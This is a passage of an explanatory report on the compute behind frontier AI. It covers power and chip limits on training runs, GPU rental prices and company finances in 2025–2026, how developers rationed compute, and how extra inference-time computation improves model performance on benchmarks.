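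Epoch AI concluded that runs of 2×10^29 FLOP were likely to be feasible by 2030 and that power would run short first, followed by chips. It did not predict that a company would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars such a cluster would cost. The low end of its power estimate would support a run only a tenth as large. If that estimate is right, fourfold annual growth in training compute would have to stop about 20 months earlier.

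### How the assumptions compare with 2025 and 2026

AI data centers have grown much faster than Epoch AI assumed in its study, which had AI capacity in North America growing by 47% a year, from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts worldwide capacity at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. If the United States had 72% of that, the same as its share of AI compute, it had over 20 GW. The worldwide figure may include capacity for chips that were not yet running, but even if only 60% of it was in use, the United States would still have had about twice as much as the study assumed.

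Individual sites have also grown quickly. New Carlisle has already reached the low end of Epoch AI's range for a single campus in 2030, and Microsoft plans to have 2,263 MW of IT power at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin by the second quarter of 2028. Two or three campuses of that size could power a run of 2×10^29 FLOP.

As far as outsiders can tell, training runs have kept up with the trend. At fourfold growth a year, the largest run would have used about 2×10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, while Grok 4 used about 5×10^26. From Grok 4's level, compute would have to grow a little over threefold a year for five years to reach 2×10^29 FLOP in 2030.

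The most doubtful assumption in Epoch AI's estimate is that a company would devote 80% of its AI capacity to one training run. In 2025, serving customers left OpenAI with only about half of its compute for all research and training. A company can concentrate its chips on one run for a few weeks, but the estimate requires it to do so for more than half a year while customers and researchers use the rest. If the company could spare only 20%, the largest run would be a quarter of the size, which would set the trend back by only a year.

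The paper with EPRI estimates how much power the largest runs will require if the trends continue:

$$\text{growth in power} = \frac{\text{growth in training compute}}{\text{growth in duration} \times \text{growth in energy efficiency}}$$

Each year, training compute has grown about fourfold, while runs have become 26% longer and chips up to 40% more efficient. Power demand has therefore grown about 2.3-fold a year (4/(1.26 × 1.4)). EPRI expects run length to grow by only 10 to 20% a year. Many runs already last more than 100 days, and a company that trains for too long risks releasing a model that is already outdated. An earlier analysis put the useful maximum at 14 to 15 months, because by then a run started later with better hardware and algorithms would catch up. If runs can't get much longer, further growth requires more chips at once and therefore more power. EPRI forecasts that the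 power demand of the largest runs will grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, from about 100 MW in early 2025 to between 1 and 2 GW in 2028 and between 4 and 16 GW in 2030.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 6 GW falls within this range, but that is weak confirmation because Epoch AI produced both estimates from much the same data. EPRI did not examine in detail whether anyone could supply this much power, and it doubts that one training run will be able to draw 10 GW by 2030. The top of the range, 16 GW, would be over 1% of American generating capacity.

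### Will longer projects slow the growth of compute?

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute would soon grow more slowly even if nothing physical prevented fast growth. Nobody knows how much money a thousand times more compute would earn, so few investors would pay for it all at once. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase and see whether the resulting products make money before deciding on the next one. Larger projects take longer to finish, so the wait between decisions grows.

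A developer can rent $30 million worth of GPUs almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year, building a $3 billion data center takes one to two years, and building a site costing $10 to 30 billion takes two to three. At $300 billion, existing chip factories are no longer enough, and a new one takes four to five years, including permits. The wait therefore grows by four to five years over four tenfold increases in spending, so Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it.

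These delays accumulate because each round of investment starts later. OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute in 2025 and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with the delays, Epoch AI expects this around 2035. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, since a company can move chips from other work to training.

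The estimate of one year per tenfold increase is rough. It comes from a handful of approximate lead times, and elsewhere in the same article Epoch AI gives eight months and says four is plausible. Epoch AI also discusses several ways to avoid the delay. Companies could apply for permits before they have the money, since the permits alone can take years. Better measures of AI's value to businesses could let investors decide without waiting for a product, and governments could pay for a crash program.

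Data centers are being built faster than Epoch AI expected. It had cited Meta's Hyperion site as a project that would take until late 2029 or 2030, but now projects that the site will reach 1,632 MW in 2028. On-site power has helped some projects avoid waiting for the grid. Distributed training could help others by splitting a run across smaller sites, which can each use a different local grid and only have to exchange results once per batch. Google has trained Gemini models across data centers in several metropolitan areas, and Epoch AI has worked out how a 10 GW run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses before they turn to distributed training, which doesn't reduce the number of chips or the total power that a run needs.

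AI companies have also been willing to commit money years ahead. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a $100 billion partnership with Amazon for up to 5 GW of capacity, less than a fifth of which was due by the end of the year. Anthropic already had more demand than it could serve and was limiting access at busy times, so it was not quite building before demand was proven. But it ordered new data centers without waiting for earlier ones to pay off.

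Epoch AI's argument fits chip factories better than data centers. Chipmakers have been much slower than cloud companies to build ahead of demand. So if lead times slow the growth of compute in the next few years, the delay will probably come from the chip industry.

### Local opposition and delays

Many Americans oppose new data centers, often because they expect their electricity bills to rise. In April 2026, Maine legislators passed a ban on building data centers above 20 MW until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it. Hindustan Times reports that lawmakers in more than ten other states were considering similar measures and that opposition is growing in countries from Ireland to Brazil.

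By one count, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data center projects in 2025. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* estimates that 1 GW costs about $30 billion, two thirds of it for chips. At that price, the affected projects would total about 5 GW, or about 16 GW if the $156 billion covers only the buildings. Either would be large compared with the roughly 20 GW that American AI data centers had at the end of 2025. However, the count combines cancelled projects with delayed ones, and a developer that loses one site can often build at another. Opposition has clearly delayed companies and cost them money, but it has not yet had a visible effect on the size of the largest sites. The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

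Stargate also seems to be roughly on schedule at Abilene, where OpenAI planned to have 1.2 GW in 2026. Epoch AI's November estimate of 824 MW of IT power corresponds to 1 to 1.15 GW with cooling. The rest of the project is much less certain. In April, Epoch AI expected Stargate to exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was operating then, and six more American sites were still under construction.

### Does power or chip supply run out first?

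Many people believe that electricity will hold back American AI. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* makes this case, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has used the same argument to claim that China will win the AI race. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) replies that the problem is overstated.

Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that building and running gas plants for a cluster of H100s would add at most about 20% to the cost of the hardware, and that this might rise to 40% by 2030. AI companies can therefore pay far more than the usual price for power if doing so gets their chips running sooner. Many firms can build power plants, and the United States added 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. Chip output responds to higher prices much more slowly than power supply does. For this reason, Epoch AI thought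 even in 2024 that power might be easier to expand than chip production, although it expected power to run short first.

It is hard to tell from market data whether chips or electricity are in short supply. GPU rents rise in either case, because customers can't use a chip without electricity. A power shortage should leave chips in storage, while a chip shortage should leave data centers partly empty. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, between 4 and 8 million were not yet running. This could reflect a power shortage, but the world's stock of AI compute was tripling every year, so many of those chips had been sold very recently. A delay of two and a half to five and a half months between sale and operation would explain the whole gap, and shipping and installation could account for much of that delay.

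By spring 2026, there were not enough chips to fill the data centers under construction, according to Ivan Chiam of the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Hindustan Times. Together with the sold-out memory and packaging lines, this makes chips the more likely limit on total AI compute in 2026 and 2027, though individual companies can still lack power at a particular site.

If the chip industry expands as planned, power could become the main limit again before 2030. Each year, chip companies have been adding about 2.5 times as much computing capacity as the year before, while chips become about 1.4 times as energy-efficient. If both trends continued, the power AI needs would grow about 1.8-fold a year, from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to about 95 GW at the end of 2027 and about 300 GW at the end of 2029. That last figure is nearly a quarter of current US generating capacity. In its 2024 study,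 Epoch AI thought that supplying data centers with more than about 100 GW would take an unprecedented effort.

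## What compute costs and how companies ration it

When chips or power are scarce, AI companies pay more for compute and have to choose which projects go without it. In 2026, the leading developers could raise money faster than suppliers could deliver chips, while many startups struggled to get either.

### The cost of a training run

The computing cost of a training run is the number of chip-hours it takes, multiplied by the price of a chip-hour:

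$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{3600 \cdot s \cdot u} \cdot p$$

C is the run's compute in FLOP, s is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, u is utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves) and p is the price of a chip-hour. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

Training Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, as Meta's did when training Llama 3.1, does 4×10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, a run of Grok 4's size would take about 350 million chip-hours and cost about $700 million at $2 per chip-hour. It would last 145 days on 100,000 H100s.

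The cost rises in proportion to the rental price. In mid-October 2026, smaller cloud companies were renting out H100s for $2.74 an hour and advertising them for $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The same run would cost $0.95 billion at the lower price and $1.2 billion at the higher one.

Owning chips can cost less than renting them. If a data center costs $30 billion per gigawatt, as Asterisk estimates, and each H100 needs 1,700 watts, the cost is about $51,000 per chip. Meta writes off most of its servers over five and a half years, according to *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026). Over that period, each chip costs about $1.06 an hour, or $1.23 with electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, and the run costs about $0.43 billion. Analysts at Citi put the cost of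 a gigawatt at $50 billion, according to *OpenAI would have to spend over $1 trillion* (Nenni). At that price the run costs $0.67 billion, and owning is hardly cheaper than renting at $2 an hour. Both results assume the chips are never idle.

The formula covers only the final run and leaves out experiments, failed runs, data and staff. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, or roughly $0.5 billion for all the models it released that year. If the same ratio held for a $0.7 billion run, the developer would spend about $6 billion more on other research compute.

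Anthropic's accounts make a total of that size plausible. The company published them in October 2026 in its S-1, the prospectus US law requires before a stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses them to estimate that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 alone.

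### GPU rental prices in 2025 and 2026

The rental price of one type of chip can differ by a factor of two, depending on the provider and the length of the rental. Around the start of December 2026, S&P Global Energy, which publishes reference prices for gas and electricity, announced daily price assessments for GPU rentals to make offers easier to compare. Other price indicators already existed, but they don't all measure the same thing.

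A contract price fixes the rent on chips for a year or more, while a spot price is for chips available now. Long contracts cover much of the world's capacity, so a small change in demand can move spot prices sharply. SemiAnalysis tracks one-year contract prices, and Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* gives its latest figure. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* and Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* both cite a spot price index from Ornn, a data company. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives "implied" prices for Blackwell chips. Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* gives Amazon's price for H100s that customers reserve in short blocks.

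| Chip | Kind of price | Price per chip-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | one-year contract | $1.70 in October 2025, about $2.70 a year later | Hindustan Times for the rise |
| H100 (Hopper) | short blocks at Amazon | $5.19 in August 2026, $5.97 in October | Westenberg |
| H200 (Hopper) | spot | $6.53 in late 2026 | Sen |
| Blackwell | spot | $2.75 in February 2026, $4.08 in April | The Decoder |
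| B200 (Blackwell) | implied | $9.52 on 28 November 2026 | EconoTimes |
| B300 (Blackwell) | implied | $10.85 on 28 November 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Blackwell | small clusters at SpaceX | about $15, cut to between $10 and $12 in late 2026 | Sen |

The H100 contract price is fairly well established. SemiAnalysis reports that it rose 60% in a year, from $1.70 to about $2.70, and EconoTimes' figure for completed rentals is almost the same. Blackwell prices are less certain. Part of the apparent jump from $4.08 in April to $9.52 in November may be a difference in method, because the two figures come from different series. The 120% rise in B200 rents between January and October 2026 is a better guide because it comes from a single series. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calculated it from Ornn's data, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

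In the same data, H200 rents rose by 160% and H100 rents by only 35%. The two chips have the same processor, but the H200 has much more memory. Customers therefore seem to be paying for memory more than for arithmetic, which would fit the shortage of HBM.

Late in 2026, SpaceX, which owns xAI and rents out much of its computing capacity, cut its Blackwell rental prices for smaller customers by 20 to 35%. Sen cites a SemiAnalysis report for this, and SemiAnalysis also claims that Anthropic won't renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering those chips to others for around $5 an hour, well below the market price of $6.53 but probably still about double what an H200 cost in January.

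### Why old chips became more expensive

A chip normally loses value because newer ones do the same work for less, but only if customers can get the newer ones. Hindustan Times reports that many couldn't in spring 2026, so they rented H100s instead. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier because compute was still scarce.

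Better models also raise the value of old chips. An H100 does as many operations per hour as it did in 2022, but the model it runs may now write software that a business will pay for. With open-weight models, anyone who can rent a few GPUs can benefit from this. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for these models keeps older chips useful for longer than accountants assume.

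Some investors blame a shortage of electricity for the high rents. Chamath Palihapitiya, who runs the investment firm Social Capital, did so after H100 rents had risen 45% since December, according to IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry*. A power shortage raises rents, but it also gives owners a reason to replace H100s with newer chips, which do more computation per watt. If owners instead keep renting out their H100s at rising prices, new chips are probably scarce too.

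Rents could fall quickly if supply overtook demand. Ken Griffin, founder of the hedge fund Citadel, compared AI to the telecoms boom around 2000, when companies laid more optical fibre than anyone needed and prices collapsed. Once a data center exists, running a chip for another hour costs little. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses about 17 cents of electricity an hour, so an owner with no better offer would gain from renting it out even at a small fraction of $2.70 an hour.

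### Spending, income and debt

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent $208.7 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Westenberg. They planned to spend more than $700 billion over the year, up from about $410 billion in 2025. These companies make large profits from other businesses, but they are also borrowing. Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle had raised over $100 billion of debt in 2026 by the end of April. Meta laid off a tenth of its staff, partly to free up cash. Google then announced plans to raise another $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

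AI developers have no such older businesses, so they have to pay for compute with revenue from their own sales or money from investors. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025 and took in $4.6 billion in revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on compute and took in $16.3 billion in revenue. The Indian Express calculates in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* that compute spending fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later.

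Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year is a poor guide to whether it can afford its chips, because about $72 billion of it is an accounting charge for notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did. The operating loss was $693 million, and in the second quarter Anthropic made its first operating profit, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

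Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It had ordered the capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute bill stayed roughly the same however many customers arrived. For the same reason, the ratio can fall when new data centers open before there are customers to pay for them, and it may already be falling. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. If compute cost nearly $10 billion that quarter, as Epoch AI reports, the ratio was about $1.70.

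The larger risk is what Anthropic has promised to buy. Tom's Hardware puts the contracts in the prospectus at about $800 billion through 2036, though some are conditional. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of contracts, 70% of which Anthropic has to pay for whether or not it uses the capacity. The five contracts with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of about $103 billion a year. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is $67 billion a year, and it would have to grow by about half to pay for these five alone. Revenue grew by 45% in that quarter, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, so the company could get through a year or two of disappointing sales, but not a decade of them.

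OpenAI's finances are harder to judge because it hasn't published a prospectus. Its 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, list revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion. Cape Fear Advisors notes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. Semafor reported that investors asked in late 2025 how OpenAI would pay for $1.4 trillion of spending commitments. A year later, OpenAI was projecting about $750 billion of spending on compute through 2030, according to The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*. The two figures may cover different periods and kinds of deal, so OpenAI hasn't necessarily halved its plans.

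Some of the money that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic returns to them as payment for compute. Both companies own shares in Anthropic, sell it compute and resell its models. In April 2026, Google said it would invest $40 billion in Anthropic, which has agreed to buy at least $114.5 billion of computing capacity from Google by 2033. These arrangements let Anthropic order chips before it has the revenue to pay for them, but if that revenue never comes, the supplier loses money as both a seller and a shareholder.

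Neoclouds, which borrow money to buy GPUs and rent them out, have the least room for error. CoreWeave, one of the largest, paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026 and planned capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion for the year, according to Fakti, a Bulgarian news site. Its chief executive said there was a limit to what it would pay to expand. At IREN, another neocloud, net debt rose from $216 million to $4.4 billion, and the share price fell by 42% in a month.

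### Does money run out before chips?

Chip rents rose for most of 2026. If AI companies had been short of money rather than chips, suppliers would have had chips left over and rents would have been falling. Anthropic held over $100 billion but describes itself in its prospectus as "compute-constrained", with more demand from customers than it could serve. It used some of that money to outbid others for short-term capacity, which moved existing chips between companies without adding to the world's supply.

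At an event on 16 November 2026, Sam Altman warned that many chip suppliers were planning around the same few customers (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*). He explained that the industry had long had essentially one supplier of AI chips, which could ask companies such as OpenAI how much they expected to need and plan its wafers accordingly. Now, he said, there are several suppliers, and each assumes that OpenAI will buy all of its chips (格隆汇, 2026, *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求*).

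For example, if a developer needs 3 million chips and talks to three suppliers about buying 2 million from each, the suppliers could together plan for 6 million, twice the real demand. This could happen with Anthropic, which buys Trainium chips, TPUs, and both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. It expects its AMD agreement to exceed $20 billion but has made no fixed dollar commitment. AMD could reasonably include those chips in its forecast, and Anthropic could still buy fewer. Some AI companies also sign contracts for more compute than they need, in case one supplier is late.

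Double counting would also weaken some of the evidence for a shortage of parts. All these suppliers buy memory from the same three companies and most of their advanced processors from TSMC. If each reserves memory for the same customer, SK Hynix can have its output booked for years even though real demand is much lower. High spot rents and SK Hynix's profits are better evidence because they reflect what customers pay now. TSMC's caution about building new factories also limits how much excess capacity the forecasts could lead to.

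Altman's warning was about future production, and he did not deny that supply was still behind demand. According to Fakti's account of his remarks, there is also a limit to how fast companies can build data centers. Altman's company would gain from cheaper chips, although warning suppliers against expansion seems unlikely to lower prices. Investors were already worried, and Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in the month before Duprey's article.

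SpaceX's price cuts are the best sign so far that demand may be weakening, but they have other explanations. SpaceX plans to install newer chips in 2027 and wants to fill its older ones first. Anthropic can leave its SpaceX contract at 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, but it has to pay for most of its other capacity regardless. It would therefore make sense for Anthropic to give up the SpaceX chips first, even if it needed more compute overall. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said Anthropic would probably keep renting from him and might want another 10 GW.

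Chips therefore limited the leading developers more than money did in 2026. Money could become the tighter limit in 2027 or 2028, when most of Anthropic's contracts will be in force. That would happen only if revenue grew more slowly than assumed in the contracts or lenders stopped financing the neoclouds.

### How developers divide their chips

OpenAI spent far more on research than on serving customers in 2024 and split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. According to its prospectus, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, or 27% of its compute spending, down from 44% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $0.6 billion. The rest, at least two thirds of the total, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

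Anthropic was short of compute for customers during the same months. If it had shifted a tenth of its research and internal compute to paid use, it could have served about a quarter more customers. It earned nearly $7 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving, so the shift would have been very profitable in the short term. Anthropic apparently expected its research to be worth more than the sales it gave up. The choice was probably less stark than these totals suggest, because customers mostly want compute during working hours and researchers can use the same chips at night.

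### Outages, usage caps and the closure of Sora

Agents caused much of the shortage in early 2026. A coding agent may call the model hundreds of times to finish one task, whereas a chatbot calls it once to answer a question. OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by the end of March 2026. The Decoder takes both figures from the Wall Street Journal. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) gives the October figure as 6 million, which must be an error because it would mean usage grew 2,500-fold in under six months.

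Anthropic had the most visible problems. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion in April, and its service often failed under the load. In the 90 days to 8 April, Claude's API was available 98.95% of the time, or nearly 23 hours of downtime. The usual standard for cloud services, 99.99%, would allow 13 minutes. The software company Retool moved to OpenAI because of the outages, even though its founder preferred Anthropic's model.

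Most companies limited use before they raised prices. Anthropic changed its session limits in late March and temporarily doubled the allowance during off-peak hours, which shifted demand to times when it had spare chips. GitHub capped use of its coding assistant on 10 April and stopped accepting new subscriptions ten days later. OpenAI began charging businesses for its coding agent by the token instead of by the message, so customers who ran long tasks paid for the compute they used. A general price increase would also have cut demand, but none of the leading companies wanted to lose customers to a rival.

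In March 2026, OpenAI also announced the end of Sora, its video generator, partly to free compute for coding and business tools. The app went offline on 26 April. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company was shelving projects for lack of compute and that she spent much of her time looking for more. OpenAI might have kept Sora if video had earned as much per chip as coding did, so the closure reflects weak returns as well as the shortage.

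Anthropic sought computing capacity from its competitors. In May, it agreed to rent more than 300 MW from SpaceX, although Musk had often criticised Anthropic. It also asked Meta, which declined for the time being, according to unnamed sources cited by Hindustan Times.

### Startups and research teams

Startups could once rent a cluster from a large cloud company without a long contract. By 2026, cloud companies often wanted a commitment of several years, up to 30% of the money in advance, and sometimes a guarantor. CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and began to require three-year contracts from smaller customers, who had previously signed for one year.

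These terms can exclude a startup that has enough money for the compute itself. In 2025, a company backed by the startup investor Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for two months. At $2 per GPU per hour, this would have cost about $350,000, but the company couldn't find a suitable contract. Y Combinator has since set up a shared cluster for its startups. Other investors reserve chips and rent them to the companies they fund, or offer to guarantee those companies' contracts.

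A long compute contract is risky for a company that can't predict its sales. If it rents too much, the payments may bankrupt it, and if it rents too little, it has to turn users away. Some startups expected more demand than they got and had to resell their compute. A signed contract also doesn't guarantee delivery. Arcee, which develops open-weight models, had a deal with a partner for funding and compute, but it fell through when the partner's data center was late.

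Researchers at the largest companies also compete for chips. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a prominent AI researcher. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI soon afterwards. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, sometimes overrides the formal process and gives chips to projects he considers important. They also said that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research.

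Shazeer may have had other reasons to leave, and researchers at any company would like more chips. But Google had these disputes even though Alphabet expected to spend up to $200 billion on capital projects in 2026. Long-term research is easy to cut because it has no customers to complain about an outage, and what a company loses by not running an experiment may not be visible for years.

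## How more computation at inference improves answers

The coding agents that strained Anthropic's service in early 2026 are an example of inference-time scaling, which means getting better results from a trained model by letting it compute more on each problem. Inference can be scaled up a lot because a single answer takes very little compute compared with training. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, which took 3×10^23 FLOP to train and needs 3×10^11 FLOP per token. A 1,000-token answer could take a million times as much compute as usual and still use only a thousandth of the compute used in training.

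### Longer reasoning

A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, whether the question is easy or hard. If it answers immediately, it can use only that amount to find the answer. In a chain of thought, the model first writes out intermediate steps, then uses them when it calculates later tokens. To multiply 47 by 86, for example, it can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them. Ten times as many tokens take about ten times as much compute, and more than that in very long texts, because each new token draws on everything before it.

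In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson couldn't plot performance against the length of a chain of thought, because developers could only turn the technique on or off. Reinforcement learning made the length adjustable. It strengthens whatever led to success. Attempts succeed more often when they split the problem into parts, catch a mistake or switch to another method, so the model gradually does these things more. Its reasoning tends to get longer even if nobody rewards length. Mathematics suits this training because answers are right or wrong, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out, and a computer can often mark them.

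OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* shows o1's score on the AIME mathematics competition rising with more compute both in the later stages of training and at inference. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that a similar model without reasoning would need ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model's score on three benchmarks of mathematics and science. That figure combines the effects of better reasoning habits from reinforcement learning and extra tokens at inference, and the extra tokens help little without those habits.

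Additional reasoning also stops helping beyond some length. Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), grouped models by half-year of release. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens did not get the highest score.

### Many attempts with a vote or a checker

Models choose each token partly at random, so the same model can try a problem many times and get different answers. If every attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

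$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With p = 5%, this is 40% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100.

When a model generates several answers, there must be a way to pick the right one. A programmer can run each candidate program against a set of tests and keep the first one that passes. Without such a check, the usual method is a vote, in which the most common final answer wins. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always be right. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, more votes make that answer more likely to win. Voting also requires final answers that match exactly, as numbers can, so it doesn't work for essays.

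Estimates for AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote many candidate programs for each problem, suggest that extra inference helps much more when answers can be checked. If AlphaCode can test every candidate, Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. If it can submit only ten candidates, it sometimes fails to select a correct one, and generating more soon stops helping. About 28 times more inference then replaces only a tenfold increase in training compute. The estimate for unlimited testing is doubtful because it is extrapolated far beyond the data, and results on easier mathematics problems leveled off.

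The formula also assumes that all problems are equally hard for the model. Suppose instead that a model has a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 5%, but 100 attempts at each problem would solve only half of them. The attempts look correlated, because a model that fails a problem once will probably fail it again. In a small example from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, but only 8 different problems in total. Two independent runs with the same chance on every problem would have solved about 11 different problems. The two runs also used different software, which should have made their results less alike.

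### Search over partial solutions

One wrong step can ruin a complete attempt. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A complete attempt then succeeds only 11% of the time, so a correct proof takes about 9.3 attempts, or 93 steps, on average. If a perfect checker could test every step as the model wrote it, the model would redo only the wrong ones and need an average of 12.5 steps.

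Search methods try to capture part of this saving. The software uses the model to generate several possible next steps, scores the resulting partial solutions, extends the most promising ones and drops the rest. Game-playing programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero do this with Monte Carlo tree search, which examines many sequences of moves from the current position. Villalobos and Atkinson tested AlphaZero-style programs on the board game Hex. For weaker programs, about 40 times more search made up for ten times less training. The trade-off favoured search more as programs approached perfect play, because larger networks alone could not reach it. The Tree of Thoughts method applies the same idea to written reasoning, and its accuracy also rises with the number of steps it examines.

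Search needs a good way to score unfinished work. In Hex, a trained network can estimate who is winning, but nobody has an equally reliable score for a partial proof or program. If the scores are poor, the search may drop a line of reasoning that would have worked.

### Agents that test and retry

An agent can often get better information by trying something out. A coding agent, for example, runs its program, reads the error message and changes the code. Each attempt builds on the last, whereas separate attempts may repeat the same mistake. Long runs eventually exceed the amount of text the model can read at once, so the software replaces earlier parts with a summary.

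Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses extra computation at inference to revise its mathematical proofs. It writes them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and corrects them when Lean reports an error. According to iXBT's *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), it solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. The full system coordinates several agents with an evolutionary algorithm. The researchers later tried a simple agent that only alternated between writing and checking on the nine solved problems. It also solved them all, but cost more on the hardest ones. Most of the ability therefore seems to come from the model and the checker, while the more elaborate search saves money.

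The total of nine is somewhat generous. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements belong to seven problems, only four of which are unambiguously solved.

### Performance against tokens on seven benchmarks

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how much these methods help on different kinds of task. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The benchmarks included TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (real software engineering problems), FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (HLE; expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations).

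Each model attempted every task in ten separate runs. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half the runs the software told it whether each answer was right. A run ended early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. The token limits were much higher than usual and covered both input and output.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
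|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that going beyond the usual limits would improve scores on the two software benchmarks only slightly. TerminalBench's gain was small mostly because its limit rose by only 37%. The last column converts the gains to a tenfold increase, and on that basis TerminalBench's curve is nearly as steep as FrontierMath's. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is between one and two problems. Some newer models may also have seen these problems in training.

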